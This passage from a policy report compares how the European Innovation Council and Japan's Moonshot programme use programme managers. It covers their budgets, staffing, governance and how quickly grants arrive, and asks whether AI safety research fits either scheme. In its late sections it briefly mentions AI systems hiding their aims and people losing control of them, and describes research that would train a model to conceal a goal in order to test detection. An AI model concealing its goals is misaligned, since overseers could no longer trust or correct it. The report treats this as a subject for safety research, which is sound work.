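Their estimate that each manager handled projects worth about €200 million a year is wrong, however. According to their own footnote, Pathfinder and Transition together had €470 million a year in 2022–2023, and roughly 40 per cent of it went through Challenges. That makes about €190 million for all nine managers, or €21 million each. Counting all of Pathfinder and Transition gives €52 million each. DARPA's managers average about $30 million, so the two agencies differ much less in money per manager than in projects per manager.

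The programme managers' agency, EISMEA, was also short of staff. The European Commission's *Study supporting the evaluation of the EU Executive Agencies* (2026), written by outside evaluators, covers the agency's work from April 2021 to March 2024. It draws on interviews with 58 people, 37 of them Commission officials or agency staff, and 3,101 replies to two surveys. EISMEA had planned for 427 staff in 2023 but had 346 at the end of the year, a vacancy rate of 19 per cent. Its operational budget peaked that year at €1.62 billion.

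The share of staff who were satisfied with their workload fell from 51 per cent in 2021 to 41 per cent in 2023. Overall job satisfaction also fell, from 82 to 63 per cent according to one chapter of the evaluation and from 65 to 55 per cent according to another. EISMEA had no policy for moving staff to the busiest programmes. It drew up a recovery plan after the 2023 survey.

### The money that follows a manager's topic

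In 2022 a little less than half of the EIC's money went to calls on set topics, according to Science|Business' *Making the case for the European Innovation Council's top down research programmes* (2022). Fuest and colleagues put the share for open calls at roughly 55 per cent. In Pathfinder's first year, Challenges received a similar share, about 45 per cent of the money.

These shares overstate the managers' influence because they include topics in the Accelerator, where managers only observe the juries. The Accelerator receives about half of the EIC's annual budget of €1.4 billion. Challenges receive €190 million a year, about 13 per cent of the budget, and even there a committee of outside experts selects the projects.

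Arzimanoglou, the manager for health and biotechnology, wanted a larger share for Challenges. In the 2022 interview he explained that the EIC kept them narrow to avoid overlap with other EU funding. His own first Challenge, on cell and gene therapy, addressed three problems: high manufacturing costs, the difficulty of producing therapies tailored to one patient in quantity, and gene delivery methods that could carry too little genetic material and were too risky. Companies already sold such treatments, but individual researchers applying to an open call might not have worked on these problems.

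Fuest and colleagues also cite evidence for open calls. A 2021 American study by Howell and others found that open calls drew younger and smaller firms, which did well on several measures of innovation but were less likely to win further funding competitions. Fuest and colleagues thought European research funding had moved too far towards topics set from above. They still favoured the ARPA model because they wanted scientists and independent managers to choose the topics, and they believed Commission officials had too much say.

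They also examined the membership of the EIC Board and found that only 4 of its 21 members were professors. Seven members had a profile in a large citation database, averaging about 2,700 citations each, compared with 18,000 for members of the council that runs the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research. Citations are a poor way to judge people who also advise on start-ups and investment, but they matter more for the Board's advice on Challenges, which depends on knowing where a scientific field is heading.

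### Who sets the strategy

Arzimanoglou left in May 2024, at the end of his four-year term and only six months after the projects in his Challenge's portfolio had published their joint plan. In an interview with Science|Business (2024) soon afterwards, he accused the Commission of tightening its control over the EIC. He said that in 2023 it had moved the staff who worked on strategy from EISMEA back to its own research directorate, that five of its directorates-general (departments) now helped oversee the EIC, and that officials were trying to restrict the managers' independence. Programme managers, he said, were fast becoming "project" managers, who look after grants and no longer decide what a field needs.

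He gave biomanufacturing, the use of living cells to make products, as an example of what independence could achieve. The EIC had begun funding biomanufacturing projects in health about three years before the EU declared the field a strategic priority in 2024. He chose the example himself, and it does not show how often managers backed fields that proved unproductive. He also proposed dividing the EIC into branches for health, digital technology and green technology, each with its own needs.

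The article includes no reply from the Commission, but the Commission had reasons for wanting more control, beginning with problems with the EIC's investments. Commission departments could not agree on how to manage the risk of the fund that buys shares in Accelerator companies. In 2022, companies that had applied in the first half of 2021 received a letter saying that the Commission could give no firm date for signing their grant contracts, according to Science|Business' *Commission appoints Michiel Scheffer as president of European Innovation Council board*.

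Christian Ehler, a member of the European Parliament, threatened to hold back €811 million from the Accelerator. Parliament withdrew the threat in September 2022, when the Commission appointed an interim outside manager for the Accelerator's investment fund. The EU's Court of Auditors and the Commission's internal auditors had meanwhile found systemic faults in the fund's governance, so EISMEA could give only a qualified assurance that it had managed its money properly in 2022. The European Investment Bank took over responsibility for the fund in January 2024.

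In October 2022 Arzimanoglou called the dispute over the fund a technical matter and predicted, "In two years' time, no one will remember it." By 2024 he was blaming the fund's troubles for the loss of independence. His complaint has some merit, because the faults were in the investments and the managers worked mainly on Pathfinder. Tighter control of the fund did not require moving the strategy staff.

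The Commission has a better argument in a 2003 regulation on EU agencies. The regulation lets it delegate programmes to executive agencies so that it can concentrate on policy, which it may not delegate. If choosing the EIC's direction counts as policy, the Commission must do it, and a manager employed by the agency can only advise. DARPA managers don't face this limit because DARPA both chooses and runs its programmes.

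Arzimanoglou's point about the five directorates-general is weaker, because their number is weak evidence of how closely the Commission watched the managers. According to the European Commission's study, the same five supervised EISMEA throughout the period under review because the agency also runs programmes for consumer protection, small companies and regional investment. Two of the five, those for research and digital technology, worked with EISMEA to repair the fund's governance.

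The evaluators confirm that some tasks of one EISMEA unit moved to the research directorate in 2023, presumably the move that Arzimanoglou described. They concluded that it had clarified who was responsible for what, but the directorate itself had commissioned the study. In a survey, only 48 per cent of grant holders and 31 per cent of rejected applicants agreed that the division of responsibilities was clear, although just 6 per cent of rejected applicants replied. Agency staff and officials praised the direct meetings between programme managers and the Commission's departments, which they often found more useful than formal reports.

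### Eight months to a grant

Fuest and colleagues also criticised the EIC for being slow. Successful teams could expect their money in about eight months, whereas an ARPA agency might need only three. They blamed complex guidelines for evaluators and a standard grant agreement of 241 pages. ARPA agencies can use contracts that avoid many of the usual federal rules. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the EIC's normal time against the fastest American case. Ranka's figures for DARPA suggest about five months.

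The delay is also common to the whole of Horizon Europe. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) gives an average of 240 days from the deadline to the signature of a grant, just within the target of 245 but up from 187 under the previous programme. Without the EIC, the average is 241 days, so EIC grants were no slower than the others. A programme manager can do little about a timetable set by the agency's general rules.

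The officials also surveyed applicants about the effort of applying and used the 17,254 replies to estimate its cost. About 44 per cent of applicants thought the work was out of proportion to their chance of success, and EIC applicants were among the most affected. In the Accelerator, 67 per cent of applicants used consultants, who charged a median fee of €12,000. The evaluation estimates a return of five to six euros for each euro of cost, but this figure covers all of Horizon Europe and relies on economic forecasts up to 2045. It does not show whether a programme manager's Challenge produces better results than an open call.

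### Stronger powers for the next managers

By 2025 several groups wanted to give the managers more power. According to Science|Business, an expert panel chaired by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese science minister, pointed out that EU budget rules left the managers far less free than their American counterparts, and that committees decided which start-ups to fund. The EIC Board agreed in its July 2025 statement that "significant challenges remain" in defining the managers' role. The table compares the Board's requests with the 2021 rules.

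| Decision | EIC manager under the 2021 rules | What the EIC Board wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Proposes a topic; the Commission adopts it unless member states block it | Member states and the Commission agree on broad areas; the manager defines the Challenge and its measures of success |
| Teams | Advises the committee that selects from an open call | Can bring projects from open calls into a Challenge |
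| Money | Has no budget to divide; can help projects to obtain additional grants | Can top up projects and combine grants, prizes and public purchasing |
| Change | Recommends changes to the agency | Can redirect projects |
| Termination | Recommends ending a project; the agency decides | Can end projects |

The change to topics would matter most, because once governments had agreed on an area such as energy storage, the Commission would no longer need their approval for each Challenge within it. A manager could react to new results without waiting for the next yearly work programme. The Board did not ask for managers to choose the first projects themselves, so a DARPA manager would still have more say in that choice.

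The Board also wanted managers' terms to last as long as a Challenge. Under the current limit, a manager can leave while most of the projects are still running, as Arzimanoglou's case suggests. DARPA accepts that its managers also leave after a few years, but they can usually start a programme sooner.

The Board, which has an interest in a larger EIC, claims in its statement that managers have made an impact, but supports this only by naming strong portfolios in biotechnology, energy storage and quantum technology. It also asked for a budget at least four times as large, to raise success rates from between 3 and 5 per cent to about 15 per cent. With the same number of managers, that would roughly quadruple their workload. The Board wanted more resources for managers but did not propose how many there should be.

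The EIC advertised for new programme managers in any field of advanced technology, with applications due by 26 September 2025. Science|Business reported, apparently about this round, that the EIC was hiring up to six people and that the Commission planned to give them more discretion to approve risky projects and close those that did not deliver. A Commission official said much of the groundwork was in place. That is true of closing projects, because under the 2021 law many are already expected to end early. To approve projects, however, managers would need either a formal vote in the selection or a committee willing to defer to them.

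### A trial in two stages

The EIC is testing the ARPA approach on a small scale with its Advanced Innovation Challenges, a pilot that began in 2026. Science|Business (2025) described it as a trial run for reforms the Commission had proposed for the period after 2027. Teams first receive a small grant to find out whether their idea can work, and those that do best receive more money to build and demonstrate a prototype. The EIC pays fixed amounts for agreed work, known as lump sums, so teams do not have to account for each cost.

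The call closed on 26 February 2026 with 709 proposals, 425 on AI in machines that act in the physical world and 284 on methods to replace animal experiments. The EIC had €6 million for 20 grants of up to €300,000 each, according to Science|Business' *High demand means that only 2.8% of applicants will receive ARPA-style European...*. Some observers blamed generative AI for the high number of proposals, because it makes them easier to write. Others pointed to shrinking national research budgets or the choice of fashionable topics.

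The applicants may have spent more on their proposals than the EIC awarded in grants. In the interim evaluation, officials estimated that a Horizon Europe proposal costs €21,000 to €32,000 on average, so 709 proposals would have cost €15–23 million. Proposals for the pilot were probably shorter than average, but even at a third of the cost the total would be about €5–8 million, roughly as much as the grants. DARPA often reduces this waste by asking for a short outline before a full proposal.

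The EIC expects about ten of the 20 projects to move on to prototypes and demonstrations in 2027, according to StartupCafe's *Fonduri europene 2027*, a Romanian report on the new work programme. The programme sets aside €25 million to complete the pilot, about 1.4 per cent of the EIC's €1.8 billion for the year. Ten projects would receive an average of €2.5 million each.

Science|Business does not say who will choose the ten. Unless the pilot departs from the EIC's usual rules, the manager will only recommend which teams advance, whereas a DARPA manager could largely decide.

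An advance estimate of ten also affects the stage gate. If 14 teams show that their ideas can work, a strict limit of ten would stop four of them, and if only six do, the EIC may feel pressure to fund four weak projects. A manager with discretion could move the money in either case. The pilot's one clear advantage over ordinary Challenges is that 20 small projects on two topics are few enough for a manager to know well.

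### Defence and dual-use technology

The managers hired in 2021 could not propose military topics, but the EIC began to support defence in 2026, after the European Commission proposed an amendment to Horizon Europe. The amendment would let the Accelerator fund dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, and let the EIC invest in growing companies that focus on defence. The 2027 work programme includes €200 million for defence investments. IO+'s *EIC selects Qblox and Thorizon for €113 million investment round* (2026) reports €100 million for the defence track of STEP Scale Up, the EIC's scheme for investments of €10–30 million in companies with strategic technologies.

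The new money goes mainly to companies that already have something to develop, so it does little for the managers. The amendment as proposed does not mention Pathfinder. A larger investment fund would not help a manager who wanted to explore an early idea for a military sensor, as a DARPA manager might.

DARPA also works for a defence department that can buy what its programmes produce. An EIC company has to find its own customers, often among national defence ministries with separate budgets. The 2027 programme offers companies help testing their technologies with public and private buyers, which may partly make up for the lack of a built-in buyer.

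### Plans for 2028 to 2034

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in July 2025, would replace the current Horizon Europe law from 2028. Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text. The Commission wants to raise the EIC's seven-year budget from about €10 billion to €34.5 billion. That is €4.9 billion a year, close to the €5 billion that the EIC Board thought necessary to match American spending on early, high-risk research alone. But the EIC would also have to fund its investments in companies from this budget.

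Programme managers would have a more active role under the proposal, according to *EIC set to receive a bigger cheque as of 2028* by SwissCore, the Swiss research office in Brussels. They would assess and guide projects and could recommend that the agency stop them, all of which current law already allows. The EIC Board had asked for managers to have the authority to end projects themselves. On this wording the agency would keep that decision, though the Commission may settle the details in later work programmes. The proposal would also create a separate track for defence and dual-use innovation.

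Experts disagree on whether the EIC should move closer to the ARPA model. In a debate reported by Science|Business in *Experts defend ERC from Commission overreach in FP10*, the policy researcher Andrea Renda argued for an EIC with clearer missions and more ARPA-like methods. The economist Reinhilde Veugelers wanted researchers to keep choosing the topics, as they do at the European Research Council. In a scheme made up only of open calls, a programme manager could build portfolios from the winners but could not set a goal.

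The larger budget would worsen the shortage of managers. The EIC has supported about 1,500 projects and companies on its present budget. If grants and investments stayed the same size, €34.5 billion would pay for about 5,000, or 500 for each of ten managers. The EIC would need about 100 managers, as many as DARPA has, to bring the load down to 50 each. Larger investments in fewer companies would reduce the number of managers needed, but would put more of the money into schemes where managers have the least say.

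## AI safety research in the two schemes, 2021–2026

By November 2026, neither the EIC's Challenges on AI nor Moonshot's Goal 3 contained a project devoted to the safety of general-purpose AI systems. Some projects came close, including EIC-funded work on AI that takes account of human values and Goal 3-funded work on robots that are safe to touch. The EIC has also announced a 2027 call whose title includes the words "safe and controlled".

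How close these projects come to AI safety research depends on how the term is defined. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) maps the field for policymakers. It covers assessing risk, which includes testing AI systems and estimating the chance that people lose control of them; building reliable systems, from defining what a system is for to verifying that it works as specified; and keeping systems under control. This scope is broad enough to include a good deal of product testing, but research on general AI systems still differs from checking that one robot works or advising its makers on ethics and law.

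### Awareness in machines

"Awareness Inside" was one of the five Pathfinder Challenges that opened in June 2021. The EIC argued in *EIC Pathfinder challenge* that a machine aware of its situation would adapt better to circumstances, and that people might not trust robots or chatbots they could not regard as aware. Each project had to develop a measurable concept of awareness that applied to machines, show what it added to a real technology, and work out the ethical limits. The EIC suggested safer robots and self-driving cars as possible uses. Every proposal also had to comply with the EU's principles for trustworthy AI.

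The second part of this reasoning raises a safety concern, because people who trust a machine for seeming aware may trust it more than it deserves.

The EIC selected eight projects, which Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's *Awareness inside* names. Their subjects range from a building that responds to its occupants' moods to machines that invent tools. The European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges* lists recommended grants for five of them, of €2.6–4 million each and €17.4 million in total.

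VALAWAI (Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence) is the project closest to AI safety. The Spanish National Research Council coordinated it, and the EU contributed €3,926,432, according to the European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI*. The money came from the 2021 Challenges call, according to *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The team wanted to build AI that acquires a system of values, uses it to decide whether an action is morally acceptable, and recognises the values of the people it deals with. They planned to try this in social media, social robots and medical decisions.

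The usual way to give a language model acceptable behaviour is to train it on selected examples and human judgements. The VALAWAI team considered this insufficient and proposed a separate architecture for moral reflection, based on a theory of how the brain shares information among its parts. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the project's report for October 2023 to March 2025, describes these results:

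- **Measures of awareness.** One of them, conditional mutual information, expresses how much one component's activity reveals about another's once the state of a third is known. Other measures cover how well a set of rules matches stated values and how value-aware users think a system is.
- **Social media.** In a debate on immigration, the moral values that people expressed separated their viewpoints more finely than other methods did.
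- **Social robots.** The team gave a conversational robot the ability to use live images and reported on six interactions with it.
- **Medicine.** Researchers were designing tools to show doctors how well a treatment protocol matches particular values.

Six interactions can illustrate a method, but they are far too few to show that it is safe. The information measure is also limited, because a system can have well-connected parts and still pursue bad aims. In March 2025, probably about 30 months into a 48-month project, the team was still setting up its experiments on the harm that existing AI does in the three fields. *VALAWAI*, a later project page from the European Innovation Council, describes the project as nearing its final phase and concentrating on its open-source tools.

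Two other projects touch on safety. CAVAA builds an architecture for awareness. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture*, CAVAA's ethics team at Oxford studies privacy and value alignment. This work is mainly ethics advice. SymAware uses symbolic logic to help machines represent situations in which people and autonomous systems act together. Its method is closer to verification, though its subject is awareness.

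### From one AI manager to a call on safe learning

Hedi Karray became the EIC's programme manager for AI in 2024, one of three appointments that brought the total to twelve, according to Science|Business. He had been a professor at the University of Technology of Tarbes in France, and specialises in semantic AI, in which people describe concepts and the relations between them in a form that computers can reason with. His EIC biography, *Hedi Karray*, mentions his work with Airbus, Thales and TotalEnergies and his commitment to "responsible AI", but not research on the safety of general models.

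The table shows how the EIC's calls on AI have treated safety.

| Call | What the EIC wants | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness Inside (2021) | Machines with a measurable form of awareness | Among the suggested uses |
| Generative AI agents for cancer (2025) | Better diagnosis and treatment | Not the main subject |
| Robot collectives (2025) | Robots that cooperate on building sites | Not the main subject |
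| DeepRAP (2026) | AI that reasons and plans better | A long-term aim |
| Accelerating Physical AI (2026) | Robots and similar machines close to practical use | A principle that products must follow |
| CLOWAI (2027) | AI agents that keep learning after release | Part of the topic |

Through DeepRAP ("Deep Reasoning, Abstraction and Planning"), the EIC wants to develop AI that overcomes current models' weakness in logic tasks and long-term planning, where they often fail even when provably correct solutions exist. CORDIS's *DeepRAP* expresses the hope that the research will lay foundations for European leadership in "safe, human-centric cognitive AI". Better reasoning could help with safety, since engineers can check a plan more easily if the system sets out its steps. But an AI system that plans well is harder to supervise if its aims are wrong, and the call summary does not mention this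 risk. DeepRAP is research on AI capabilities, and its safety benefits are indirect.

CLOWAI stands for "Safe and Controlled Continual Learning in Open World for Reliable AI Agents". *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, an online essay, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates while in use. Such an agent poses a safety problem because a test it passed in January may no longer hold for the version in use in June. CLOWAI will count as research on general AI systems if the EIC chooses projects on general agents, but the EIC could instead fill the portfolio with projects on warehouse robots.

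EU-Büro's *EIC Pathfinder*, a German guide for applicants, gives a budget of €82 million for the three Pathfinder Challenges of 2027. If the three shared it equally, CLOWAI would have about €27 million, enough for six projects at the usual maximum of €4 million. Applications are due on 29 September 2027.

### What Goal 3 requires

Moonshot's Goal 3 has dealt with safety mainly through the robot's body and public acceptance. MEXT's *R&D concept of “Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn...”* (2020), the education ministry's paper for the first call, contains only a promise to consider a system for bringing in researchers on ethical, legal and social issues. Toshio Fukuda, the goal's first director, encouraged such researchers to take part so that society would accept the robots, and asked applicants to explain how they would take these issues into account.

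There was some peripheral work on trust in software, but it did not amount to a research programme. Ichiro Hasuo of the National Institute of Informatics gave a seminar on logical methods for trust in computer systems in July 2021, according to the website of the Harada Project, Kanako Harada's effort to build a robot scientist. JST also held a joint public event in November 2021 on living alongside avatars and robots.

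Yasuo Kuniyoshi's 2025 call was a little stricter, requiring applicants for the largest projects, but not the smaller ones, to address ethical, legal and social issues. Kuniyoshi also expected designs in which the body does part of the controlling to bring "assurance of safety and reliability", among other benefits. His example is passive walking, in which a machine's weight and shape keep it stable without a computer. This is sound engineering, but it would not reveal whether a learned model had misunderstood an instruction.

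His rule that applicants state the disturbances their robot would face tests whether the robot finishes the task. The rule could be more useful if a reviewer added a list of things the robot must never do, such as pull a trapped arm through a sleeve.

The count of zero comes from comparing the Singapore map with the EIC's AI calls, the eight awareness projects and the 25 projects Goal 3 has funded since 2020. This comparison could miss a safety task inside a larger project, or a safety project in Pathfinder's open call.

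### Where the EU and Japan fund this work

The EU pays for more research on trustworthy AI through its ordinary calls. In January 2026 the Commission opened two calls on digital technology and industry worth €307.3 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026). The larger, worth €221.8 million, covers trustworthy AI services, data, robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds. More than €40 million of it is for internet software, which leaves at most about €180 million for all the other subjects, and the share for safety must be much smaller.

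HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), an overview by the agency that manages many of these grants, describes projects on transparency, reliability and accountability. b2match's *KETs 2026 EU Brokerage Event* lists a 2027 topic more relevant to the most capable models, the "EU Frontier AI Initiative", for AI solutions that are safe and need less computing.

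No programme manager runs these calls. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) sets a budget, an expected grant size and an expected number of projects for each topic before anyone applies. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It needs reliable tests for its work, so it is a natural user of safety research.

Japan's government opened an AI Safety Institute within its Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024. The institute publishes guidance on evaluating AI systems and, unlike JST, does not distribute research grants. JST supports university research on trustworthy AI through CREST, its scheme for team grants, which is separate from Moonshot.

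### A robot that must stay within limits

To see how a safety programme would move through the two schemes, suppose a neural network controls a care robot that helps people out of bed, and the robot must never press on a person with more than a set force. A programme manager wants methods that can verify that the robot stays within this limit, and could try at least three approaches.

One team could test the robot many times. If the robot has a chance *p* of breaking the limit in one trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, these would take about 104 days of continuous operation. The result applies only to the conditions tested, and the team has to start again if the robot later learns something new.

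Another team could try to prove that the limit holds by calculating the largest force the network could command for any sensor reading within a given range. Such calculations tend to overestimate. If a signal *a* lies between 0 and 1, then *a* − *a* is always 0, but a method that treats the two occurrences of *a* as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors can build up over the many layers of a large network until the calculated force exceeds the limit, even though the robot's real force never would.

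A third team could leave the network unchanged and build a simple guard that measures force and takes over when the force gets too high. Engineers can check a small guard far more easily than a large network. But the guard depends on its sensors, and a robot that stops halfway through lifting someone may hurt them too.

These methods have different weaknesses, so they suit a portfolio. European Commission slides on the Pathfinder Challenges explicitly allow a portfolio of competing approaches.

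#### In the EIC

The manager would need a Challenge on the topic, and the dates of DeepRAP show roughly how long that takes. European Innovation Council's *EIC Work Programme 2026* (2025) is a second draft from June 2025. Agence Europe's *European Innovation Council’s 2026 work programme provides €1.4 billion* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted the final programme on 6 November. OVGU's *Horizon Europe*, the Magdeburg university's list of calls, gives an opening date of 28 July 2026 and a deadline of 28 October. The last two waiting times in the table assume that the EIC keeps its 2021 promise of a result after five months and a signed grant after eight.

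| Step | Who decides | Time | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic enters the work programme | Commission, unless member states block it; the Board advises | At least five months | The Commission prefers other topics |
| Teams prepare proposals | Each team | Nearly a year from adoption to deadline | Nobody proposes one of the methods |
| Selection | Evaluation committee, with the manager's advice | Five months | A score below 4 on excellence |
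| Grant agreement | EISMEA; member states can object to larger grants | Three more months | An objection, or failure to agree terms |
| Research | EISMEA, on the manager's recommendation | Up to about four years | Missed milestones |

The first grants would arrive in June 2027, two years after the second draft. Innovate UK Business Connect's *EIC Pathfinder Challenge DeepRAP Presentation* (2026) told applicants that the Challenge guide would set out the "portfolio considerations" for selection in advance. The manager should therefore write the need for all three methods into the guide, since it would be hard to add later.

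A manager with this idea in November 2026 has missed the 2027 programme and would have to wait for 2028, when a new EU research law is due to apply. At DeepRAP's pace, the grants would follow in summer 2029. By then, Karray would have reached the four-year limit on his contract.

If the robot teams are eligible for CLOWAI, they could apply in September 2027 and would have their grants by about the end of May 2028. This is the quickest route through Pathfinder because the EIC has already chosen the topic.

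The call closest in subject to AI safety was Accelerating Physical AI, one of the two topics in the EIC's pilot of staged grants. First-stage grants last up to nine months and second-stage grants up to two and a half years, according to the European Innovation Council's *What is the EIC Advanced Innovation Challenges?* CORDIS's *Accelerating Physical AI* lists robot assistants among the call's applications, but applicants needed a laboratory prototype and a letter of intent from a possible user or a robotics integrator. A university group with a verification method and no robot would have struggled to qualify.

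New teams cannot join in 2027. According to BayFOR's *EIC Advanced Innovation Challenges* (2026), applicants for the second stage present their work to an expert jury, which considers evidence of market interest alongside their earlier results. The jury might favour a robot that works well but cannot be shown to be safe over a safety proof with no customer.

#### In Moonshot

| Step | Who decides | Time | What could end it |
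|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | CSTI sets the goal, and ministries the fields | Already settled for Goal 3 | No place for verification in a programme on humanoids |
| Choice of manager | JST, after Kuniyoshi and outside experts select | Six and a half months in the last call | Poor fit with the call |
| Programme shaping | Manager, under the director | Three to four months in ImPACT | The director drops part of the plan |
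| Research | Manager, under the director; JST decides at reviews | Next review April–September 2028 | A poor review, or a new direction from CSTI |

Once a call opens, Moonshot can be quicker than the EIC, taking less than a year to get from the call to a research plan, but nobody knows when the next call for Goal 3 will open. Verification could have fitted the elemental category, which funds new ideas with at most ¥100 million per project. That might pay for one of the three methods.

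Moonshot managers have a faster option that the EIC lacks, because they can add a research group without an open call. The manager of a care-robot project could bring in a verification laboratory within months if the director agreed. But the laboratory would not be independent, because the manager would be paying for tests of his or her own robot and could stop them. The director could avoid this by setting up a separate project to test all the robots in Goal 3, so that the robot managers could not suppress the results.

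CSTI could end the work by changing direction, even if the work succeeded. In November 2025 it ended eight projects this way, including five with the top grade.

### What managers could add

Supporters of the ARPA model would say that AI safety needs a programme manager. The field has few established departments, and its researchers are spread among computer science, control engineering, law and philosophy. A manager could state the problem precisely and bring these researchers together.

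The awareness Challenge gives this argument some support. The eight projects met at workshops, ran a special session at a 2024 conference and took part in an art and science event in Venice. VALAWAI produced a common vocabulary that other teams could use. But the EIC had defined awareness so loosely that teams worked on mood-sensing buildings and medical protocols under the same title. They have reported no common test that all eight systems could take. A safety manager would have to define the problem more narrowly, as a force limit does.

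The resources for bringing teams together are also modest. The European Innovation Council's *FAQs EIC Pathfinder* advises each project to set aside at least ten person-months for joint activities, which programme managers develop in consultation with the teams. If a person-month costs €8,000, ten cost €80,000, or 2 per cent of a €4 million grant.

A manager can also drop failing methods. If the proofs for the care robot were still useless after two years, more money should go to testing or to the guard. Moonshot is better suited to this, since a director can propose moving money between projects. In the EIC the agency would decide, and it could spend the savings on something unrelated. In safety research, though, a negative result may be valuable. A manager should not count a project as a failure if it shows that a popular test cannot detect a dangerous fault.

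### Objections and replies

Governments have to approve the topics, and they may prefer those with economic benefits. The European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges 2026* presents DeepRAP's safe AI together with competitiveness and technological sovereignty. But CLOWAI shows that a topic with safety in its title can get through the EU's procedure. The AI Act also gives governments a reason to want better tests. Approval would be harder to get in Japan, because none of Moonshot's ten existing goals is about safety and adding one would need a decision by CSTI.

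The delay before funding arrives is a stronger objection. The Commission circulated the awareness topic in November 2020, and the Oxford part of CAVAA began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A call about the chatbots of 2020 would have been out of date before the money arrived. Projects can adapt, as VALAWAI did when it used large language models in its robots. A manager can also choose a problem that outlasts any one model, such as verifying a system that keeps changing. Tests of the newest models suit neither scheme because they are needed within weeks.

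The pilot on physical AI moved faster. Its call opened on 3 December 2025, less than a month after the Commission adopted the work programme, and closed twelve weeks later. According to Science|Business' *The European Innovation Council will pilot ARPA-style challenge calls on physical AI*, the EIC will use the pilot to plan wider ARPA-style funding from 2028. If the EIC applied the same timetable to early research, it could cut most of the year that DeepRAP's applicants waited.

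Both schemes expect commercial use, but to different degrees. Under Moonshot's Goal 3, the robots of 2030 are supposed to attract private investors. EU-Büro explains that the EIC's Pathfinder requires only a proof of principle and does not fund the application of a technology, although applicants must still describe how their work could transform a market. A safety project can do so with a plausible account of its use in certification or insurance. This objection therefore applies much more strongly to Moonshot and the EIC's later-stage schemes.

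A related problem is that AI safety research lacks buyers. A robot maker might pay for a guard that prevents injuries, since injuries cost it money. Nobody, except perhaps the few companies that make general models, has as direct an interest in an experiment that shows whether such a model conceals its aims. Regulators could create demand by requiring tests, but they can only require tests that work, so public money has to fund their development first. This favours a public scheme, provided its juries do not ask for evidence of market interest.

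Money for computing is limited too. A €4 million grant spread over four years gives €1 million a year, which pays for about ten researchers at €8,000 a month each and leaves almost nothing for computing. Large companies cannot apply to Pathfinder on their own, and the companies with the most capable models do not have to give European or Japanese projects access to them. Teams can do some work without those models, such as verifying small controllers on ordinary machines, or training a freely available model to hide a goal and seeing whether others find it. Whether the results apply to the most capable models is uncertain, and researchers can find out only with access to those models.

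Finally, there are too few managers. Karray's calls already range from abstract reasoning to robots, though another EIC manager covers AI in health care. Kuniyoshi supervises fourteen projects. One person could know a portfolio of six safety projects well, so the EIC could solve the shortage by hiring one more manager with a background in safety.

### The UK's version

The UK gave AI safety its own programme, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA follows the ARPA model and calls its programme managers programme directors. Safeguarded AI pursues mathematical guarantees of how systems will behave, an aim close to that of the care-robot example. The programme did not need a Challenge approved by member states or a goal set by a cabinet council.

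ARIA has since rewritten the plan. The second version of its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides the work into two parts. In the first, researchers develop tools for describing systems in formal mathematical terms and for helping people and AI write and review those descriptions. The second applies the tools in fields such as software verification, hardware security and the control of physical machines. The original version also had a part devoted to machine learning.

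The EIC's procedures make this kind of change difficult. A programme that can change course midway can respond to new developments in AI, but researchers who planned their work around the abandoned part have less security than they would under a four-year EIC grant. The new plan is also about mathematical tools in general. Some of its applications, such as hardware security, matter whether or not an AI system is involved, so ARIA's freedom does not guarantee that the work will stay centred on AI safety.

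ARIA expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. An EIC jury looking for market interest, or a Moonshot reviewer looking for a prototype that investors would back, would find that case hard to accept.
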